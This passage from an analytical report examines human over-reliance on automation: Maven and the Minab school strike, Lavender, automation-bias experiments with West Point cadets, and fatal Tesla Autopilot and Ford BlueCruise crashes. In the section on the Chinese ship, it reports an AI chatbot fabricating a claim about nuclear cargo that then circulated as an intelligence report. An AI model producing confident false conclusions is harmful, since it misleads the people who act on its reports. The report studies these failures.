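An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

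There should have been further chances to catch the mistake before the strike. Former military officials told Albergotti that military lawyers usually examine CENTCOM's list of fixed targets, and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, the reviewers can have computer vision compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab, or whether CENTCOM carried out "target vetting", an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping target vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

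The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. Those images would date from about 2019, when the playground had been visible from above for at least a year, so their age alone would not explain the error. Perhaps nobody looked at them closely, or perhaps reviewers who had read that the site was military saw what they expected to see.

### The dispute over the cause

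In March 2026 former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, all unnamed, told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame because they had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. By this account AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have exposed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

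Bloomberg's sources blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel had reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings.

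The two accounts are mostly compatible. Albergotti's sources explain how a wrong entry stayed in the database, while Bloomberg's describe why nobody caught it before the strike. The accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the choice of this target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably come from the old list of fixed sites, but Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes, reported that Maven had recommended it. Both could be true if Maven took the site from the database and presented it to planners. Where the accounts conflict, Bloomberg's deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the inquiry, while Albergotti's were largely describing normal practice.

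The evidence is strongest for over-reliance on the database. The entry was wrong long before the war, and planners could have chosen the same target from it without any AI.

Over-reliance on Maven would be an omission error, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. How much they could infer from that absence depends on what the software checks. Suppose that ten of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings. If the software flags nine of them and raises no false alarms, only one remains among the 991 targets that pass. If it does not check for outdated entries, all ten remain, and the absence of a warning is no evidence that an entry is current. According to Palantir, Maven was not meant to find bad intelligence. The evidence that staff thought otherwise is thin, because it comes from unnamed officials and concerns only "some" personnel,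 who may not have included the people who approved this strike.

Lack of time may explain why nobody caught the wrong entry in the final days, though it cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong for years. If looking up a site on a public map takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 83 hours. That is just over eight hours each for ten people, or a week of twelve-hour days for one. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, as Zhang (2026) also reported in July in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

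Time was therefore short partly because the Pentagon's leaders had created a shortage of people. This resembles what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation by managers. Planners also had less reason to hurry than air-defence crews do, because buildings do not move. They could have left a doubtful site for another day, and the delay would usually have mattered little compared with the risk of hitting a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

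### Changes since the strike, and the unpublished inquiry

The clearest change is that Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would rule it out and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Palantir evidently believes that software can do such a check, which supports Albergotti's sources on that point but doesn't show how well the check works. Staff now have more reason to trust a target when Maven flags nothing, so it is important to measure how many bad entries still get through.

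Less is known about what CENTCOM has changed in its own reviews. By August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring its civilian-protection programme (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the programme although all the top commanders he polled in 2025 wanted to keep it. In July, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work. If the few remaining staff have no time to check its output, the assistant could recreate the problem it was meant to ease.

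The military began an independent investigation of the school strike in Iran in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

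The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but people may still have relied too much on AI if whoever approved the target did not check it properly.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, the false information came from an AI system and not, as at Minab, from an old record. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a mistaken intelligence report. The report, which had circulated across the military that spring, claimed that a ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither the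 Pentagon nor the command involved gave CNN a comment.

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying the components, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out without further checks, according to Torres's *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (2026).

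CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. One source called the report "entirely false". The chatbot may have invented the cargo, or it may have misread a real but ambiguous record.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes passages from CNN in which the number of sources varies by detail. Four people said the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI to produce it and found the chatbot's mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that an analyst discovered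 the problem, whereas in CNN's account the analyst had caused it.

The analyst over-relied on a model and made a commission error. Using AI a second time improved the presentation but did not test the claim. The officers who planned the boarding, by contrast, seem not to have known that a chatbot was behind the trained analyst's report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Training these officers to be sceptical of chatbots would have done little good unless the report had also been labelled as partly written by AI.

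Lack of time is a weak explanation for the late check. Officials checked the report when the operation was about to begin, so they could probably have done so before sending up aircraft. Schuler writes that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Without a rule about who must check and when, each reader could assume that someone else had done it.

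CNN's sources also said that other AI fabrications had occurred in the intelligence community, and that younger analysts tended to use the tools uncritically. They gave no error rate, and this case is no basis for estimating one. It came to light after a dramatic operation nearly went ahead, but a false report that led to a less dramatic decision might never become public.

### Israel's Lavender system

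Reports about the war in Gaza describe over-reliance on a model on a much larger scale, though the Israeli military disputes them. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

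If the 90% figure held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking their sex would have caught only the errors involving women. Lack of time does not fully explain such short reviews, because a hundred people could have spent ten minutes on every name in about 62 hours of work each. It is unknown whether ten minutes would have been enough to find the mistakes, but confirming only that a target is male does not test whether he is a militant.

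The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Officers can over-rely on a database as easily as on a model, so how carefully people checked Lavender's output matters more than what it is called. The officers' accounts and the military's denial contradict each other about how careful those checks were. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be better evidence than either.

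## Experiments on target identification with cadets and the public

Experiments can record what people thought before they saw a system's advice, which wartime accounts seldom do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify military aircraft with help from an adviser.

### The aircraft task

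Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The first five rounds were easier. In the harder rounds that followed, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always identify the aircraft from the picture alone.

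After the participant answered, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification. This adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

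The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was right about half the time no matter how the adviser was described. Participants had no way of knowing this.

The experiment collected all the data needed for the four-cell measure, but Horowitz and Kahn mainly analysed how often people changed their answer. People did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn treated frequent switching after AI advice as a sign of automation bias and infrequent switching as a sign of algorithm aversion. Switching is a loose measure of either, because it corrects an error whenever the advice is right.

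The task was also very hard for most people. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a system described as well tested, so much of this switching was reasonable even when the advice was wrong.

### How switching varied with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience of using it or writing code. People with no background switched after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with some background and fell to 16% for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this rise and fall before collecting the data. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand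 it. They argue that novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

The evidence for the last part of the curve is weak. The percentages come from a regression in which the probability of switching, *p*, depends on the background score, *x*, with other characteristics held constant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289x - 1.547x^2.$$

If *c* is set so that *p* is 20% when *x* is 0, the formula gives 16% only when *x* is 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the formula gives just under 20%, about the same as for people with no background. The formula also puts the peak at a score of 0.42, although three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. However, the unadjusted averages peak at a lower score, near the middle of the sample, which gives the predicted shape some support.

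People who switch less often do not necessarily make better switches. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI made corrections in about half of the switches that changed the outcome, as expected by chance. For those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to accept, but the people with more background may also just have been better at reading the pictures.

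### The repeat at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

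The researchers tested three hypotheses:

- Cadets would show more automation bias than the public, perhaps because fast-moving warfare encourages officers to delegate to machines.
- Cadets would show less automation bias, because West Point teaches them about AI and about making decisions under pressure.
- Cadets would show less algorithm aversion, because military training accustoms them to decision aids.

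The researchers scored errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. They counted switching to a wrong answer as automation bias and failing to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice, all rounds | 23% | 14% |
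| Automation bias, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, share of those rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which supports the second hypothesis and contradicts the first. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, their odds of following it were about 61% lower. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The 95% confidence interval for their adjusted rate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

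The gap looks wider if only right first answers are counted. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, the public gave up about 35% of their right answers after wrong advice, and the cadets about 11%.

Kahn and colleagues found no reliable difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public, and concluded that the third hypothesis had failed. But their aversion figures are hard to accept. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44% or 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten right recommendations. This is possible only if nearly all their first answers were wrong, but the cadets had scored 77% in practice. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, the similar rates are not evidence that cadets under-relied on AI as much as the public did, and they don't support the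 paper's finding that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young people in the public sample. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It is a sensible habit, but it could not improve anyone's score in this experiment because the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

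### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, since the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

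Skill at the task is a strong rival explanation. Cadets could often identify the aircraft unaided, while the public was close to guessing. In the earlier survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got every practice picture wrong. The West Point analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are too few to measure skill well, so the adjustment removes only part of any difference in skill. If everyone in the public sample had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, close to the actual 25.

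An experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much people's uncertainty can affect whether they defer to a machine. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot disagreed with their answer at random half the time. When it did, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who kept their answer had initially been more confident (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49). By comparison, the public in the aircraft task changed their answer in at most 46% of disagreements and the cadets in at most 28%.

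Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public, so knowledge of AI probably did not protect the cadets. Something else about West Point, such as practice in making decisions, may have helped, but the study did not measure it.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. West Point selects its students, who have also chosen to join the Army, so cadets may have been more careful or more self-assured before they arrived. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested. Most of the cadets were men, while most of the public sample were women. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because both groups saw the same pictures,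 but people's experience of AI being confidently wrong had changed by 2025.

The study also does not show how officers would behave in a war. Participants faced some time pressure, but they earned nothing for accuracy and had no other tasks to attend to. Michael Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but asked about their trust in AI, not their use of its advice.

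### Telling people how a system errs

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people rely on a detection system more appropriately when they know its false-alarm rate. Seventy adults searched sonar images for naval mines, helped by a system that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The system was right on 83% of images throughout, but it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block of trials and 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned the false-alarm rate before each block.

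Those who knew the rate trusted the system more. They were also about equally willing to report a mine in both blocks, while the others reported more mines when the system raised more alarms. But knowing the rate did not make them better at telling mines from other objects. People averaged 81% and 82% right with the system's help and 84% in a later block without it, so the advice brought no overall gain.

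*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested an automated aid that helped people judge whether others had hostile intent. Participants agreed with the aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong. Explaining its individual recommendations did not change this rate, though it raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Some participants would have been wrong without the aid, so it misled them in fewer than 71% of these cases.

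Experiments with Israeli military personnel produced different results. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports that two experiments with 2,015 personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), a co-author's account of the research, reports that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

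These results give reason to doubt that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But approving fewer strikes on an AI system's recommendation is under-reliance only if the system is at least as reliable as the officers. The experiments also tested individual decisions, whereas Lavender's users reportedly hurried through long lists of names. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

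### False alarms and misses

Operators may need to respond in opposite ways to systems with the same overall accuracy. Suppose that two collision warning systems for drones each make 30 errors in 100 encounters, 50 of which are dangerous. If all of the first system's errors are false alarms, only 63% of its alarms are true, but every encounter without an alarm is safe. If all of the second system's errors are misses, every alarm is true, but only 63% of the encounters without an alarm are safe. A well-calibrated operator would double-check the first system's alarms and the second system's silences.

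Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested how people respond to this difference. Sixty-eight participants monitored a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani (2025) lists four versions of the aid in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation of the same research. One version was always right, and the other three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one tended towards false alarms and another towards misses. The researchers measured "compliance", which means agreeing with the aid when it gave a signal, and "reliance", which in this line of research means only agreeing with the aid when it was silent.

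Participants agreed with the aid's alarms less often when it was prone to false alarms, and with its silence less often when it was prone to misses. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), which reported an earlier pair of drone experiments, had distinguished the effects of false alarms and misses in the same way. Jackson and colleagues also made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, so the difference in behaviour cannot be due to false alarms being harder to overlook.

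Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, and Yamani reports that trust grew during the experiment only when the aid was always right. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown whether people had learned to doubt the aid's alarms or its silence. Participants changed their behaviour in the right direction, but the published summary does not show whether they changed it by the right amount. Yamani concedes that an error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high. People may adjust much less well to a system that fails once in a thousand times, because they see too few errors to learn from.

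A follow-up, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), suggests that doubts about one machine can reduce trust in another. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. Working with an unreliable drone appeared to make them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. Testing the reliable drone on its own would not have revealed this under-reliance.

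## Drivers supervising Tesla Autopilot and similar systems

Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must constantly supervise it. SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards, defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2, as is Ford's BlueCruise. From Level 3 upwards, the system also monitors the road, but at Level 3 a person must still take over when alerted.

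Takeover time is how long a driver needs to regain control. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them in non-urgent conditions. At 70 mph, a car travels about 100 feet every second. People react faster in an emergency, but a Level 2 system may not prompt them at all, in which case the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

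The failures are also rare. If a driver has to intervene once in 10,000 miles, and covers that distance in a year at an average of 50 mph, they spend 200 hours watching for one event that may last five seconds. A driver who looks away a tenth of the time will miss one failure in ten years, on average, so they are unlikely to learn from experience that the habit is dangerous. A million drivers with the same habit would miss 100,000 failures a year.

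### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The car left its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier, and Huang died in hospital. The barrier stood at the far end of a gore, the paved triangle between a highway's through lanes and an exit lane. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order changes.

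| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | Followed another car at about 65 mph, with the cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | Steered left towards the gore, 560 feet from the barrier |
| 3.9 seconds | Was fully inside the gore, no longer detected a car ahead, and began to speed up from 62 mph |
| 0 seconds | Hit the barrier at 71 mph |

From the moment the car steered left, its sensors detected no hands on the wheel. Huang did not brake or steer. The collision warning and emergency braking did not react either, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not barriers. Investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered into the gore. Tesla's engineers thought it had briefly lost track of the lane, or had followed the line on the left of the gore because it was bolder than the faded one on the right.

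Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of Huang's trip. Early on, it twice displayed a reminder to hold the wheel, once followed by a chime. It gave no warning in the final 15 minutes, although his hands were repeatedly off the wheel for more than 10 seconds. At the speed Huang was travelling, behind another car, the software allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first reminder. It detected hands by the slight turning force they put on the wheel, which is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking.

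A strategy game was open on Huang's phone, and the phone's data use in the last 11 minutes matched online play. The same game had been active during his commute on each of the previous four days, with Autopilot on. The board could not tell whether he was holding the phone but concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

Huang knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash he wrote to a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show two earlier occasions when Autopilot steered left, apparently near the same gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the car within two seconds, so the 5.9 seconds he had on the day of the crash would probably have been enough if he had been watching. Fok and Weld judge reliance by what a person could have known beforehand. Huang's reliance was also wrong by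 this forgiving standard, because he had good reason to distrust Autopilot at that spot, whatever its record on the rest of his route.

The board found that the crash happened because Autopilot steered into the gore area between diverging lanes and Huang did not respond, owing to distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. It added that Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers had made his inattention easier. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Tesla had said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. That statement is compatible with the board's findings but omits Autopilot's role in the crash.

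It is less certain that Autopilot caused the distraction. Nearly 10% of American drivers were using a phone at any moment during daylight in 2018, most of them presumably without automation. The board did not report how Huang used his phone when he was steering the car himself.

Huang's death also had a cause unrelated to reliance. A crash cushion in front of the barrier had been broken for 11 days. The driver who broke it had hit it at more than 75 mph and survived. The board concluded that Huang would most likely have survived too if California had repaired the cushion.

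Three other crashes strengthen the case against the design. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove under trailers crossing the road, killing their drivers. In Culver City, California, in 2018, a Tesla hit a parked fire engine after the car ahead had changed lanes. The board found that the drivers in all three crashes had relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla told drivers in its instructions that the steering function was for highways without cross traffic, but the software let them use it on any road where it could detect lane markings. After the Williston crash, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers for better ways of checking that drivers were engaged. By 2020, only Tesla had not officially replied.

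### The Tempe crash

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car's experimental system to do all the driving, with an employee behind the wheel to step in when it failed. The employee had trained for this job but streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the main factor and Uber's inadequate precautions against complacency as a contributing one.

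The board's separate report on Tempe found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video it recorded of its operators. The operator was trained and paid to watch the road but looked away. The crash supports Hawley's doubt that training alone can make people reliable at watching for rare events, though one crash cannot show whether employees generally supervise better than car owners.

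### The federal Autopilot investigation

Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall. It closed its first Autopilot inquiry, which followed the Williston crash, in 2017 because it had not identified a defect trend. It opened another in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22002) in June 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that in 16 such crashes Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, on average. Most of the drivers received a collision alert, but only just before the crash.

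The analysis covered about two million cars, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. This is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused, as the breakdown in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) makes clear:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
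| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, evidence inconclusive, or Autopilot unrelated or not fully on | 377 | 15 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 135 crashes where records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

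Most of these drivers therefore had time to react, even if they could not always have avoided the crash, but they were not paying attention. The figures do not measure how common inattention is among Autopilot users, because drivers who were watching and braked in time would not appear in crash records.

Drivers could accidentally switch off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel hard enough, but the cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 crashes after such a switch-off that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering stopped. Some of the drivers probably relied on Autopilot to keep steering because they didn't realise it had stopped. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering on their own.

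NHTSA concluded that Tesla combined weak checks on driver engagement with a permissive system. The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival carmakers used words such as "assist".

### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot (recall 23V838). It accepted that the controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Its software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver.

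The Washington Times (2024) reported that when NHTSA closed investigation EA22002 in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency also opened a new inquiry into the recall because updated cars had continued to crash and Tesla had let owners decline or reverse part of the remedy. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion.

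To judge whether the update reduced crashes, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile before and after it, not just count later crashes, because the number of cars and the miles they drive on Autopilot also change. But NHTSA found large gaps in Tesla's crash data.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

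Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, arguing that such large awards discourage useful inventions.

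Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine in 2023 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

The Miami jury held the driver, McGee, 67% to blame for over-relying on Autopilot and Tesla 33% liable for encouraging him to do so. These percentages are moral and legal judgments and do not measure how much Autopilot's design contributed to McGee's behaviour.

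### Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, which gives the driver more kinds of error to catch. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with it, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, carried by 新浪汽车 as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A separate inquiry from October 2024 concerned four crashes in poor visibility.

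A driver can have less time to react when the car sets off through a red light than when it approaches a stopped lorry. The driver may see the light well in advance but cannot know that the car will run it until the car fails to slow down or starts to move. To supervise safely, the driver must then brake before the error is certain, and a driver who often does this loses much of the system's convenience.

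Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, which killed one person, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five before impact. He mostly looked at the console screen, where the navigation would have been, yet the camera system that checks for distraction rated him attentive.

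In Philadelphia the driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The board found over-reliance in both cases, but in Philadelphia it is hard to separate from the effects of alcohol and speed.

Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not brake for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking on a highway is dangerous. A separate emergency braking system can in principle respond at any speed, but Ford told the board it would not expect that system to respond in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection against a stopped car on a road where Ford offered hands-free driving.

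The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had often felt the car slow down behind moving traffic could reasonably have expected it to brake for a stopped car too. Better information would have corrected that belief, but it would have helped the San Antonio driver only if it had also made him look up.

Ford responded that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. But a system that works as designed can still expose drivers to a danger they do not expect.

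NHTSA has its own investigation into Ford's BlueCruise, EA25001. It lists four crashes, two of them fatal, and three deaths. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). It is unclear how far this investigation and the ones into Full Self-Driving have progressed since.

### False braking and drivers who switch assistance off

Ford's choice reflects the problem of rare dangers described earlier. A car passes far more signs, bridges and parked vehicles than stopped vehicles in its own lane, so even if its sensors seldom mistake a harmless object for an obstacle, it can brake needlessly more often than it brakes for real obstacles. Drivers may then stop using the system. Designers can reduce needless braking by making the system less sensitive, but it then misses more real obstacles and relies more on the driver, who gets fewer reminders to stay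 alert.

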